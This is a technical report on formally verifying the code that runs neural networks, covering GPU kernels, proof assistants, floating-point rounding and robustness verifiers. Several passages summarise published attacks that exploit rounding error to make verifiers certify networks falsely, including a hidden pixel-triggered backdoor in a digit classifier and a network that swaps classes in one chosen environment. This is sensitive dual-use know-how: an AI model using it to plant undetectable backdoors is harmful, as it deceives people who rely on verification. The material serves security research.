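# Formally verified neural-network inference: what can be proved about the code that runs a model

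## What there is to prove about a running neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights, that are set during training. Inference means evaluating the trained function on an input, such as an image or a piece of text converted to numbers. This consists mostly of multiplying and adding large arrays of numbers, and for large networks it usually runs on a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that carries out thousands of these operations at once. Formal verification means using a machine-checked mathematical proof to show that a program does what a precise description says it should. For inference, the goal is to prove that the program on the chip computes the function that the trained network defines.

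Engineers usually test GPU code by running it on a few random inputs and accepting it if the output is close to that of a trusted reference. Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, applied stricter checks to 2,638 machine-generated GPU routines that had already passed such a test, and found 39.5% of them broken in ways that no choice of threshold would make acceptable. Stricter tests still cover only the inputs that somebody ran, while a proof covers every input that meets its stated conditions.

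### One layer, from formula to chip

Networks consist of layers, and a very common pair is a linear layer followed by a ReLU. The linear layer takes a list of numbers $x$ and returns weighted sums of them, each with a constant added. ReLU then replaces every negative result with zero. For output number $i$:

$$y_i = \max\Big(0,\; b_i + \sum_{j} W_{ij}\,x_j\Big)$$

If the input is $x = (4, 1)$ and the first row of weights is $(1, -2)$ with constant $-3$, the sum is $-3 + 4 - 2 = -1$, which ReLU turns into 0. If the second row is $(3, 0.5)$ with constant 1, the sum is $1 + 12 + 0.5 = 13.5$, which ReLU leaves unchanged. A layer in a large language model does the same thing with thousands of inputs and outputs.

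This layer can be described at several levels between the formula and the chip. The highest level is the computation graph, which a framework such as PyTorch can extract from a model. The graph has one node for the linear operation, one for ReLU, and an edge for the array that passes from the first to the second. It specifies which operations happen and what each depends on, but it does not necessarily specify the order in which a machine adds the terms of a sum.

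Below the graph are kernels, the routines that carry out one operation or several on the GPU. Programmers often write them in CUDA, NVIDIA's dialect of C++. A simple kernel for the whole layer looks like this:

```
__global__ void layer(float *W, float *x, float *b, float *y, int m, int n)
{
    int i = blockIdx.x * blockDim.x + threadIdx.x;
    if (i < m) {
        float acc = b[i];
        for (int j = 0; j < n; j++)
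            acc += W[i*n + j] * x[j];
        y[i] = acc > 0.0f ? acc : 0.0f;
    }
}
```

The GPU runs many copies of this function in parallel. Each copy is a thread, a sequential stream of instructions with its own index, and here thread `i` computes output `i`. Threads come in blocks of up to 1,024, so a layer with 1,500 outputs might start 2,048 threads, and the test `i < m` keeps the extra 548 from writing past the end of the array. *Kuiper* (Martínez, Köpcke and colleagues, 2026) examines a matrix-multiplication kernel built the same way and lists what must hold even for a program this simple: the threads must cover every output cell, no two may write to the same cell, nothing may modify the inputs while the kernel runs, and every index must fall within its array. A program has a data race when two threads access the same memory location, at least one of them writes, and nothing fixes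 which goes first.

NVIDIA's compiler translates the kernel into PTX, the company's documented intermediate instruction language. The loop body becomes a few instructions that load numbers from memory and, typically, a single "fused multiply-add" that multiplies two numbers and adds the product to the running total. GPUs cannot run PTX directly. NVIDIA's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing* explains that another program, `ptxas`, translates it into machine code, which differs between GPU generations. The graphics driver can also do this translation when the application starts, even for a GPU released years after the developer built the application. One PTX program therefore corresponds to many machine-code programs, some of which do not exist yet.

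Outsiders can see little of what happens below PTX. *Reverse Engineering the CUDA Software Stack* (Stapleton, 2026) lists the compiler, the driver library and the mathematics libraries as proprietary, and NVIDIA has not fully documented the machine code. Many proofs about GPU programs stop at PTX for this reason. The last level is the chip, which executes the machine code. It may run the multiplications of a large layer on matrix units, which are circuits that multiply small matrices in one instruction.

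### What a proof consists of

A proof about the kernel starts from a specification, a precise statement of what the program must compute. One possible specification for the layer assumes that `W` holds $m \cdot n$ numbers, `x` holds $n$, `b` and `y` hold $m$ each, and `y` overlaps none of the others. It requires that, when the kernel finishes, `y[i]` equals the formula above for every $i$ below $m$ and all other memory is unchanged.

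The proof also needs a semantics, a mathematical definition of what a program, graph or instruction does on every input. A graph's semantics is fairly easy to define. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) assigns a function to each kind of node and evaluates each node after the nodes it depends on. GPU code is harder because neither CUDA nor the hardware has an official semantics. Martínez and colleagues describe their own semantics as a best effort based on the documentation and earlier research. *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (Koska, Koska and Koska, 2026) defines a semantics for part of PTX, which permits more outcomes rather than fewer where NVIDIA's manual is ambiguous. This may make it impossible to prove that a correct kernel is correct, but it lowers the risk of accepting a proof for an incorrect one.

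With both, one can attempt a refinement proof, which shows that a lower-level program behaves only in ways that a higher-level description allows. Refinement is transitive, so if the machine code refines the PTX, the PTX refines the kernel, and the kernel refines the graph, then the machine code refines the graph. Anyone who lacks a proof of one of these links has to assume that it holds.

If we assume real-number arithmetic, the main step in proving the kernel above correct is to show that after $j$ passes through the loop, `acc` equals $b_i + \sum_{l<j} W_{il}\,x_l$. This equation is a loop invariant. It holds before the first pass, when `acc` is $b_i$, and continues to hold because each pass adds the next term. After $n$ passes, `acc` equals the sum in the formula, and the last line applies ReLU. Koska and colleagues used such an invariant for a matrix-multiplication kernel of 42 hand-written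 PTX instructions. Their complete proof takes 1,923 lines because it also has to establish which thread writes where and what each read from memory can return.

People check proofs of that length with a proof assistant, software for writing definitions and proofs and checking them by machine. In Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, a small core program called the proof checker accepts or rejects the finished proof. An SMT solver, such as Z3 or cvc5, works more automatically. Given a formula made of logic and arithmetic, it tries to decide whether any values satisfy it. To show that `i*n + j` never leaves the array, one asks the solver for values that would make it do so. If the solver establishes that none exist, the property is proved. F*, the proof assistant that Martínez and colleagues use, has no small core checker, and its proofs depend on its full type checker together with Z3. Solvers save a lot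 of work, but proofs that rely on them can be fragile. According to Lean (2026), slides about the proof assistant and its history, Z3 helped Microsoft catch thousands of defects, yet minor edits to a program could break the proof of the whole program. Leonardo de Moura, who created Z3, started Lean in 2013 to merge automatic and interactive proof.

Whatever the tools, a proof depends on a trusted base, the parts that must be right but that nobody has proved. For Koska and colleagues, it includes the specification, the model of PTX, the code that reads PTX into Lean, Lean's proof checker, `ptxas` and the hardware. They also assume that the kernel never triggers an operation whose result the PTX manual leaves undefined. The trusted base can be larger. Programs written with TorchLean can call compiled CUDA kernels, but Lean does not check their code, as TorchLean's *GPU and CUDA Boundaries*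 warns, so any claim about such a run requires trusting those kernels.

Even the proof checker, or "kernel", can have bugs. In August 2026 the Lean project had to deal with soundness bugs in its kernel, which could let it accept a false theorem. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean responded by including four additional checkers, so that users can run the same proof through all of them. One has a proof of its own consistency. Another is a Rust translation of that checker, with a proof that it refines the original's checking algorithm. A fault would now go unnoticed only if it were present in every checker. For GPU proofs, mistakes seem more likely in the specification or the model of PTX, which have no comparable safeguard.

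### Two questions under one name

"Neural network verification" can mean two different things. The older and larger literature proves properties of the network as a function. The standard example is robustness, which means that for every input $x$ in some region $B$ around a given image, the correct label $y$ scores higher than every other label.

$$\forall x \in B:\quad \mathrm{margin}(f(x), y) > 0$$

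George and colleagues report a small example, a classifier of handwritten digits that labels 349 of 360 test images correctly. For 318 of them, a checker written in Lean certified that changing each of the 64 input values by up to 0.02 cannot alter the label. This result is about $f$ and does not cover its execution on a GPU.

The other undertaking takes $f$ as given and concerns the program $P$ that is supposed to compute it:

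$$\forall x:\quad \mathrm{run}(P, x) = f(x)$$

A proof that the code computes $f$ correctly does not imply that $f$ is accurate, robust or safe. Even a network that mislabels every image can have a verified implementation. Nor does a robustness certificate for a network rule out bugs in the code that runs it, such as a kernel that reads the wrong row of weights. TorchLean's *Why Verification Matters* therefore states implementation correctness and robustness as separate theorems, and treats accuracy and floating-point error as further properties.

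The two kinds of theorem can be combined. If every score the program computes is proved to lie within $t$ of the true score, the gap between two scores can shrink by at most $2t$. So if the function's robustness margin is proved to exceed $2t$, the running program is robust too. Without a value for $t$, the robustness proof covers only the idealised network. George and colleagues call this difference between the model under analysis and the model in operation a "semantic gap". $t$ is rarely zero because of how computers store numbers.

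### Floating-point numbers

Most networks run on floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation. The common 32-bit format, float32, uses one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent and 23 for the digits after the leading 1, which gives a precision of about seven decimal digits. There are $2^{23}$ steps between each power of two and the next, so the gap between neighboring numbers doubles at each power. The gap is about 0.00000012 just above 1, and 8 between 67,108,864 and 134,217,728.

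When the exact result of an operation falls between two representable numbers, the machine normally rounds it to the nearer one. In the normal range, a correctly rounded float32 operation has a relative error of at most $2^{-24}$ (about 0.00000006), which is called the unit roundoff $u$. A compiler that merges a multiplication and an addition into a fused multiply-add can change the last digit of the result, because the fused operation rounds once instead of twice. Inference also uses 16-bit and smaller formats, in which representable numbers are much farther apart.

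The format also has three kinds of special value. A result too large to represent, beyond roughly $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ in float32, becomes infinity. An operation with no sensible answer, such as infinity minus infinity or zero divided by zero, produces NaN, "not a number". Ordinary arithmetic on a NaN gives another NaN, and any greater-than or less-than comparison with a NaN is false. Zero has a sign, so there are two zeros, +0 and −0. They compare as equal, but their bits differ, and dividing 1 by them gives plus and minus infinity respectively.

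Rounding breaks a rule that everybody learns at school, that the order of a sum does not matter. In float32,

$$(100{,}000{,}000 + 1) - 100{,}000{,}000 = 0$$
$$(100{,}000{,}000 - 100{,}000{,}000) + 1 = 1$$

If the layer above has $b_i = 100{,}000{,}000$ and products 1 and $-100{,}000{,}000$, the formula gives 1 but the kernel returns 0. Neighbouring float32 numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so 100,000,001 rounds to 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0. A kernel that added the two large terms first would return 1.

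Real layers seldom contain numbers this unequal in size, and changing the order of a sum usually changes the result only slightly. But fast GPU code splits long sums among many threads and merges the partial results. George and colleagues point out that the order of some parallel sums can vary from run to run. The same program may therefore produce different bits on the same input.

### How strong a guarantee a proof gives

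It follows that "this kernel is correct" can mean several things. Four guarantees recur, and they run roughly from weak to strong.

**Memory safety and absence of data races.** Every access stays inside its array, and no two threads conflict. *LARK* (2026), a system for proofs about machine-written kernels, divides a kernel at its barriers, the points where threads wait for one another, into phases. Write $W(u)$ and $R(u)$ for the memory locations that a parallel unit $u$ writes and reads within one phase. For any two distinct units $u_1$ and $u_2$ in the phase, *LARK* requires

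$$W(u_1) \cap W(u_2) = \emptyset \quad\text{and}\quad W(u_1) \cap R(u_2) = \emptyset.$$

Under this condition, the order in which different units act does not affect the final memory, so the rest of the proof can treat the kernel as a sequential program. *LARK* therefore proves race freedom first. Tests are poor at finding races because races depend on timing. Sutter (2026), in *A Team of Researchers from Columbia and CertiK Introduce TensorLean*, reports that the verifier TensorLean found a race that had not appeared in 17,760 test runs of FlashAttention-4, a widely used set of attention kernels.

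Proving that code is safe does not prove that it computes the right answer. *Provably Safe and Fast GPU Kernels in Rust* (Pasham, 2026) gives the example of a programmer who types a minus sign in place of a plus, which makes the result wrong but leaves the code safe.

**Equality in exact arithmetic.** This property holds if the kernel would compute the specified formula using real numbers, without rounding. Koska and colleagues prove it, as do Martínez and colleagues for floating-point kernels. *RESOLVE* (2026) also compares programs with an "algebraic" specification that ignores numerical error. Such a proof rules out a wrong sign, a wrong index, a missing term or a wrongly transposed matrix. Koska and colleagues justify ignoring rounding by arguing that correctness in this sense has a yes-or-no answer that does not depend on the application, and that numerical accuracy means little without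 it.

A proof over the real numbers doesn't cover the ways floating-point numbers differ from them. Both orders of the sum above pass, though one returns 0 and the other 1. The layer kernel also passes, despite a defect in how it handles NaN. If `acc` is NaN, the test `acc > 0.0f` is false and the kernel writes an ordinary 0, which erases an error signal from earlier in the network. PyTorch's ReLU would have passed the NaN on. The proof misses this defect because NaN is not a real number, so the proof has no case for it.

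A guarantee of **output within a tolerance** means that the computed number differs from the specified one by no more than a stated amount. According to Sutter, TensorLean proves that the algebraic error is zero, which is the exact-arithmetic guarantee, then bounds the rounding error separately and combines the two results. This is the guarantee that supplies the $t$ needed to transfer a robustness margin.

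A tolerance allows a range of outputs, so two GPUs, or two runs on one GPU, can produce different results that are both within it. If a language model's two most likely next words are nearly tied, a difference within the tolerance can change which word the model outputs. Infinities and NaNs need separate rules because the distance to a NaN is undefined.

**Bit-exact equality** means that the output agrees with a floating-point reference in every bit. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, 2026) sets this standard for float32 kernels written by language models. The paper's system rejected one kernel because its ReLU returned −0 for the input −0, where the reference returns +0. The two versions are the same function over the real numbers.

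Requiring bit-exact agreement makes the order of summation part of the specification, so a faster kernel that adds in another order fails even if it is more accurate. Matching the reference also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because if the reference loses the 1 in the sum above, a bit-exact kernel must lose it too. Agreement also depends on functions such as the exponential. Browne and colleagues treat the exponential as an unknown function that the reference and the kernel share, so their theorems apply to a real run only if both call exponentials that agree on every input. This can fail when one runs on a CPU and the other on a GPU.

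Proving one property in this ranking does not necessarily prove those below it. Koska and colleagues and Martínez and colleagues prove that a kernel gives the right answer if it finishes, but not that it finishes. TensorLean proves termination as well. Browne and colleagues first translate each kernel into a sequential program, assuming it has no data races, and check its safety with a separate tool. With Claude Opus 5 writing the kernels for 30 benchmark problems, they proved bit-level equivalence for all 30 problems and safety for 23, but only 22 had both proofs for the same kernel.

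## Where proofs in exact arithmetic fail for the program that runs

Most robustness verifiers, the programs that search for robustness proofs automatically, assume exact arithmetic. They show only that the margin is positive, not that it exceeds $2t$, which would extend the proof to the running program. This is usually enough for an ordinary network and input, because float32 rounding changes the scores by much less than the gap between them. The proof can fail for the running program when the margin is tiny, or when someone who wants a wrong answer can choose the input or the weights.

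The verifier can also return a false result, even about the exact function $f$, because it too is a program and usually computes in floating point for speed.

### Attacks on verified networks

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) shows how to exploit both weaknesses. It attacks MIPVerify, a "complete" verifier, meaning that in principle it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. MIPVerify turns the robustness question into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here, those variables record whether each ReLU is on or off. A commercial solver, Gurobi, then looks for the smallest margin anywhere in the allowed region around an image.

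Their attack changes only the input image. They dim a test image as far as they can while MIPVerify still declares the network robust around it, to within about one part in ten million. They then use the verifier to find the worst input near that image, where the margin is positive but tiny. Finally, they add random noise of up to 0.0000002 per pixel, staying inside the allowed region, and keep any change that lowers the margin PyTorch computes. Noise this small barely affects the true scores, but it changes the rounding errors, which can push the computed margin below zero.

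Jia and Rinard tried this on 32 handwritten digits and 32 small color photographs, with five PyTorch implementations of convolution, two on a CPU and three on a GPU. They found a misclassified input for 82 of the 320 combinations of image and implementation, including at least one for every implementation. Winograd convolution, a fast algorithm with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82. In 18 cases the noise was unnecessary, because the implementation already misclassified the worst input the verifier had found. The largest margin the noise overcame was 0.00032. In many of the other cases, they found no misclassified input because the solver timed out before the search got close enough to the boundary.

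Incomplete verifiers, which may fail to prove a true property, have looser bounds that offer some protection. One of them, CROWN, verified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the specially dimmed ones, all of which MIPVerify had accepted. To get a false proof from CROWN, Jia and Rinard had to design the network as well. They set the bias of one neuron so that, in exact arithmetic, its maximum input is exactly zero and ReLU always outputs zero. CROWN merges consecutive layers before it bounds them, so its rounding errors differ from those of a program that runs the layers one by one. In all five implementations, rounding raised the neuron's input slightly above zero for some network input, which changed the class.

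Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, made the gap as wide as they liked. Their network contains a neuron that computes

$$C = \max(0,\; \omega B - \omega + 1)$$

where $\omega$ is a huge constant and $B$, the output of an earlier neuron, lies between 0 and 1. When $B = 1$, the exact answer is 1. A program that adds the 1 last also gets 1. But if $\omega$ is larger than $2^{53}$ and the program adds the 1 earlier, even 64-bit arithmetic can round it away, and the neuron outputs 0. The deployed network adds the 1 last. The solvers behind MIPVerify rearrange the constraints in ways that are hard to control, and they lose it. Here the running program agrees with exact arithmetic, and the verifier is wrong.

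Zombori and colleagues ran MIPVerify with three different solvers on 8,500 settings of $\omega$ and a second parameter. Each time, MIPVerify returned the false result that the network puts every input in the same class. A weight above $2^{53}$ looks suspicious, so they also spread $\omega$ over 20 or 50 layers. With 50 layers the typical weight is between 2 and 3, and the attack still worked almost every time.

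They then built this switch into a digit classifier as a backdoor. If the top-left pixel, which is 0 in every test image, rises above 0.05, the network shifts its answer to the next digit. MIPVerify reported that an attacker who could change each pixel by up to 0.1 could cause errors on 4.38% of the test images, the same figure as for the clean network, when the correct figure was 100%. A simple defense is to add random noise of up to one part in a billion to every weight. This left the accuracy unchanged and disabled the switch about half the time. When the switch survived, MIPVerify found the backdoor for 98.3% of the test images. The defense targets only this construction, though, and Zombori and colleagues conjecture that other numerical attacks are possible.

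A better verifier would catch that network but not the reverse trick, in which the exact function is harmless and the deployed program loses the 1. A designer can build a network that classifies correctly in exact arithmetic and in most environments, but swaps its classes in one chosen environment with a different number format or order of addition on the chip. A verifier that reasons about the exact function cannot detect the swap, because its result is correct for that function.

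Whether a proof in exact arithmetic is enough therefore depends a lot on who supplied the weights. If the network came from an untrusted source, the proof gives little assurance about the deployed program, even when the reported margin is large, because a designer can scale the scores. Jia and Rinard multiplied theirs by ten million to make them look natural. If the user trained the network, an attacker controls only the inputs, and the danger is mostly limited to inputs whose margin is close to the size of the rounding error.

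Verifiers have changed since the attacks of 2020 and 2021, but they can still produce wrong proofs. *SoundnessBench* (2024) planted 206 counterexamples in 26 networks, trained so that standard attacks would not find them, and exposed bugs in three leading verifiers: α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Such a test can catch any kind of bug, not only rounding errors. The developers of α,β-CROWN have since proposed a similar benchmark for the field's annual competition, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) describes how rounding also produces counterexamples to certificates based on a limit on how fast a network's output can change.

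### Verifying the C code directly

One response is to verify the code that computes $f$ instead of reasoning about $f$ itself. Software verifiers check assertions in C programs, and many of them model float32 arithmetic bit by bit, which can reveal faults that do not exist over the real numbers. For example, the activation function SoftSign, defined as $x / (|x| + 1)$, never decreases over the real numbers as $x$ grows, but in float32 it sometimes does. An input of 15 gives 0.9375, but the slightly larger input 15.00000286 gives 0.93749994. Adding 1 to the larger input takes the denominator just past 16, where float32 numbers are twice as far apart as they are just below 16. The denominator rounds up, so the quotient is too small.

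The example comes from *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025), which tests eight software verifiers on 912 C programs written for the purpose. The programs range from single mathematical functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Each contains an assertion, which is true in 450 programs and false in 462. Manino and colleagues established whether most of the assertions were true by construction, by trying every float32 input or by running known counterexamples. For 125 of the true assertions, which they took from VNN-COMP, they had to rely on verifiers that assume exact arithmetic. Each verifier had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory per program.

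| Verifier | Correct | Wrong | Timeout | Out of memory | Unknown or error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 80 | 340 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 539 | 211 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 243 | 292 | 180 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 482 | 58 | 313 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 292 | 265 | 318 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 754 | 1 | 109 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 894 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 390 | 152 | 361 |

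On average, a tool got 11% of the programs right and 3% wrong. It ran out of time on 37% and out of memory on 15%, and on the remaining third it gave up or reported an error, often because it did not support some function. CBMC shows no timeouts because it returns an error code instead. Of the 225 wrong verdicts, 215 were false alarms. In the other ten, which are more serious, PeSCo reported that a faulty network was safe.

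ESBMC has the best record among the tools that gave no wrong verdicts. All the paper's authors work on ESBMC, but they ran the 2024 competition version unchanged. Other versions did worse. The 2023 version gave 295 wrong verdicts, largely because of a bug in one of its proof algorithms that nobody noticed until the first edition of this benchmark appeared. The 2025 version solved 231 programs correctly but got ten wrong, and the 2026 version got none wrong but solved only 114.

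Many false alarms come from functions such as the exponential. The C standard leaves their accuracy to each implementation, so a verifier needs some assumption about their results, and CBMC's is often that they can return any number. Manino and colleagues repeated the experiment with the source code of each of two mathematics libraries included: MUSL, an ordinary library whose results have small errors, and CORE-MATH, which rounds its results correctly. With MUSL, CBMC's wrong verdicts fell from 121 to 25 and Pinaka's from 82 to 5, with little change in the number of correct ones. With CORE-MATH, wrong verdicts fell only to 69 for CBMC and 24 for Pinaka.

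Other tools did worse with the libraries. With MUSL, PeSCo's wrong verdicts rose from 10 to 45, CPAChecker's from 0 to 17, and ESBMC's from 0 to 3. ESBMC also solved fewer programs, 147 with MUSL and 131 with CORE-MATH, probably because it had more code to analyze. 2LS, DIVINE and UAutomizer returned "unknown" for all 912 programs with MUSL, including those that never call a mathematical function.

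Size is the harder limit. On average, the tools were right 42% of the time on single layers with two to ten inputs, but less than 10% of the time on small complete networks. On the largest group, 296 programs built from networks trained by reinforcement learning, the average was 3%, and all the correct answers came from CBMC. Those networks have a few hundred neurons, whereas verifiers that assume exact arithmetic can handle more than a million.

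The same study gives a rough idea of how often exact and floating-point answers differ when nobody is attacking. VNN-COMP verifiers had refuted 208 of the properties that Manino and colleagues translated into C. For two of these, none of the known counterexamples worked in the C code. Disagreement seems rare in ordinary networks, though this check could not detect new counterexamples that appear only in floating point.

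### Verifiers that account for rounding

Network-level verifiers can account for rounding, usually through interval arithmetic with directed rounding. The verifier stores each number as an interval and, after every operation, rounds the lower end down and the upper end up. The interval therefore always contains the true value, as well as the result of any program that performs the same operations in the same order and precision. The result of a program that uses Winograd convolution or a 16-bit format may fall outside the interval, so Jia and Rinard ask developers of such verifiers to state which implementations their results cover.

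Tsao and Talbot introduced a verifier of this kind, JET, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, a workshop paper from July 2026. JET treats every layer as a constraint between intervals and looks for an input that violates the property. It narrows the intervals forwards from the allowed inputs and backwards from the violation. If an interval becomes empty, that part of the input region contains no counterexample. Otherwise, JET runs the network on the midpoint of that part. If the midpoint is not a counterexample, JET splits the part in two and repeats the process. It stops searching any part narrower than 0.000001, and can then no longer prove the property.

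Accounting for rounding makes verification slower. Tsao and Talbot gave each tool five minutes on each of nine networks with a single hidden layer. JET solved two and timed out on the other seven. Both of the networks it solved have counterexamples, yet α,β-CROWN on a CPU and PyRAT on a GPU reported both as safe. PyRAT also has a CPU mode with sound rounding, but it solved only one of the nine because repeatedly switching the processor's rounding mode is slow. PyRAT's GPU version cannot give the same guarantee because PyTorch offers no control over rounding.

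The comparison puts the faster tools at a disadvantage because Tsao and Talbot switched off the search for counterexamples that normally runs before the proof. With that search on, and in its competition settings, α,β-CROWN had made no errors on this benchmark. NeuralSAT solved eight of the nine and Marabou solved six. Neither gave a wrong answer, though neither guarantees sound rounding.

Every component of a verifier also has to be sound. RefinePoly uses bounds designed to be sound in floating point, but it combines them with an ordinary mixed-integer solver. When Zombori and colleagues tested it on 980 unsafe images for their backdoored network, it declared 33 of them safe. An exact solver, which works with fractions and never rounds, would avoid this. But Jia and Rinard point out that its results would apply only to an inference program that is also exact, and in 2020 they knew of no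 deep learning library that provided one.

### Margins with a proved bound

The argument that a large margin absorbs rounding error works only with a proved bound on that error. Jia and Rinard reject the practice of verifying a network for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel and then claiming robustness only up to 0.09999, because nothing connects the slack to the size of the error.

In *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) first choose an allowed error $\delta$ and prove that a controller stays safe even if every output is off by up to $\delta$. The tool Daisy then generates code whose rounding error provably stays below $\delta$. For a cruise-control network with 256 ReLUs and about 12,000 parameters, allowing for the error lengthened verification from 2 minutes to 9, and generating the code took another hour and a half. For two aircraft collision-avoidance networks,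 verification went from 19 minutes to 27 and from 16 to 19, and generating the code took about another hour and three quarters for each. These networks are small, and the generated code uses fixed-point numbers, which are evenly spaced, on a reprogrammable chip. The method does not yet give a bound for a large floating-point model on a GPU.

Some systems leave no room for numerical error. Teuber and colleagues describe a robot that can only stand still or drive towards a wall. Once it reaches the wall, the only safe speed is exactly zero, so any error, however small, can cause a crash, and no amount of precision is enough to prove the robot safe. They found a similar fault in a published cruise-control strategy that was safe in exact arithmetic but relied on braking at exactly the maximum rate. They had to change the strategy and prove it safe again.

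Quantization, which restricts a network's numbers to a coarse grid, can remove the error instead of tolerating it. Jia and Rinard suggest making every activation a multiple of $s_0$ and every weight a multiple of $s_1$. Each exact product, and each sum of products, is then a multiple of $s_0 s_1$. If the program's error is at most $E$ and

$$s_0 s_1 > 2E,$$

then the exact answer is the multiple nearest to the computed one, and rounding to it recovers that answer. The order of addition no longer matters, and a proof in exact arithmetic applies to the program as it stands. $E$ can be a very loose bound, but somebody still has to prove it, and the network has to work well with such coarse numbers.

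## Writing a specification of the network that can be executed

A proof about a network, or about a program that runs it, needs a complete and unambiguous definition of the function $f$. The files engineers use to exchange trained networks do not contain one. Most verifiers read ONNX, a format that describes a network as a graph of standard operations, but Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that ONNX has no formal semantics. A working group began defining one for part of ONNX in 2024 and has not announced a release date.

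Writing the network as a program inside a proof assistant can fill the gap. The definition can then appear in theorems, and because it also runs, anyone can compare its outputs with PyTorch's. TorchLean, the Lean library by George and colleagues, is the most developed example.

### Tensors with their shape in the type

A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions, such as a list, a matrix or a batch of images. PyTorch finds out only while a program is running whether the shapes of two tensors fit together. In TorchLean the shape belongs to the tensor's type, so if a program feeds 8 numbers into a layer that expects 10, Lean rejects it before anyone runs it. The definition builds larger tensors from smaller ones:

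$$\mathrm{Tensor}_\alpha(\mathrm{scalar}) = \alpha, \qquad \mathrm{Tensor}_\alpha(\mathrm{dim}(n, s)) = \mathrm{Fin}(n) \to \mathrm{Tensor}_\alpha(s)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the kind of number in the tensor, and $\mathrm{Fin}(n)$ is the set of whole numbers from 0 to $n-1$. A matrix with two rows and three columns is a function that takes a row number and returns a row, which is itself a function from column numbers to entries. An index outside the array has the wrong type, so no proof has to rule it out. The definition does not specify whether a machine stores the matrix row by row or column by column.

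Proofs follow the same recursion. To show that $a + b = b + a$ for tensors, one proves it for single numbers and then for each index of a larger tensor. With a flat array, the same proof would need arithmetic on memory offsets. But long chains of functions are slow to evaluate, so TorchLean can rebuild a tensor as an ordinary array with the same values.

Types do not catch every mistake. PyTorch silently stretches a small tensor to match a larger one (broadcasting), and a bias stretched along the wrong axis can produce a tensor with the right shape but the wrong values. TorchLean makes the programmer write each broadcast explicitly, so the mistake is easier to see, but Lean will still accept the wrong axis if both axes have the same length.

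### A graph evaluated in order

TorchLean represents a network as a list of nodes. Each node has a number, an operation, an output shape and a list of parents, the nodes whose values it uses. Parents must have smaller numbers than the node itself, which excludes cycles and fixes an order of evaluation. If node $i$ applies operation $\tau_i$ to parents $p_1, \dots, p_k$, its value is

$$v_i = [\![\tau_i]\!]_\alpha(v_{p_1}, \dots, v_{p_k}),$$

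where $[\![\tau]\!]_\alpha$ is the function that TorchLean assigns to the operation for numbers of kind $\alpha$. One pass through the list gives every value. Proofs about a graph work by induction over the same list: assume that a property holds for the earlier nodes, then show it for the next.

The two-output layer from the start of this report has weights $(1, -2)$ and $(3, 0.5)$ and constants $-3$ and 1. The table evaluates it for the input $(4, 1)$, and then for every input within 0.1 of $(4, 1)$ in each coordinate.

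| Node | Operation | Parents | Value for one input | Value for the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | input $x$ | none | 4, 1 | [3.9, 4.1], [0.9, 1.1] |
| 1 | constant $W$ | none | the weights | the weights |
| 2 | constant $b$ | none | −3, 1 | −3, 1 |
| 3 | matrix product | 1, 0 | 2, 12.5 | [1.7, 2.3], [12.15, 12.85] |
| 4 | addition | 3, 2 | −1, 13.5 | [−1.3, −0.7], [13.15, 13.85] |
| 5 | ReLU | 4 | 0, 13.5 | [0, 0], [13.15, 13.85] |

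Users write code that looks much like PyTorch, and TorchLean translates it into such a list. George and colleagues prove that, for a restricted class of programs, the resulting graph returns the same result as the source program for all inputs and weights, or fails with the same error. They have not yet proved this for every program that TorchLean accepts.

### One definition, three kinds of number

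The operations work over any number type $\alpha$ that provides arithmetic, comparisons, a few constants and functions such as the exponential. Changing $\alpha$ changes how the same graph is interpreted.

Over the **real numbers**, the layer computes $y_i = \max(0,\; b_i + \sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j)$, the formula from the first section.

In **float32**, every operation rounds. Write $\oplus$ and $\otimes$ for rounded addition and multiplication, and suppose that the matrix product adds its terms from left to right:

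$$s_{i,0} = 0, \qquad s_{i,j+1} = s_{i,j} \oplus (W_{ij} \otimes x_j), \qquad y_i = \mathrm{max}_{32}(s_{i,n} \oplus b_i,\; {+0})$$

The CUDA kernel in the first section starts its running total at $b_i$, whereas the graph adds $b_i$ last. If $b_i$ is 100,000,000 and the products are $-100{,}000{,}000$ and 1, the kernel returns 1. The graph adds the two products first, loses the 1 to rounding, and returns 0. A bit-exact specification must fix one of the two orders and define what $\mathrm{max}_{32}$ returns for NaN and −0.

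Over **intervals**, each input $x_j$ becomes a range from $\underline{x}_j$ to $\overline{x}_j$. Split the weights into $W = W^+ - W^-$, where $W^+$ keeps the positive entries and $W^-$ holds the sizes of the negative ones. The ends of the output range are

$$\underline{y}_i = \max\Big(0,\; b_i + \sum_j \big(W^+_{ij}\,\underline{x}_j - W^-_{ij}\,\overline{x}_j\big)\Big)$$

$$\overline{y}_i = \max\Big(0,\; b_i + \sum_j \big(W^+_{ij}\,\overline{x}_j - W^-_{ij}\,\underline{x}_j\big)\Big)$$

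A negative weight swaps the ends of the range, because the largest input then gives the smallest product. George and colleagues prove, for a chosen set of operations, that if every input lies in its range, every node's value lies in its computed range. In the table, this shows that the first output is 0 for all the infinitely many inputs in the region.

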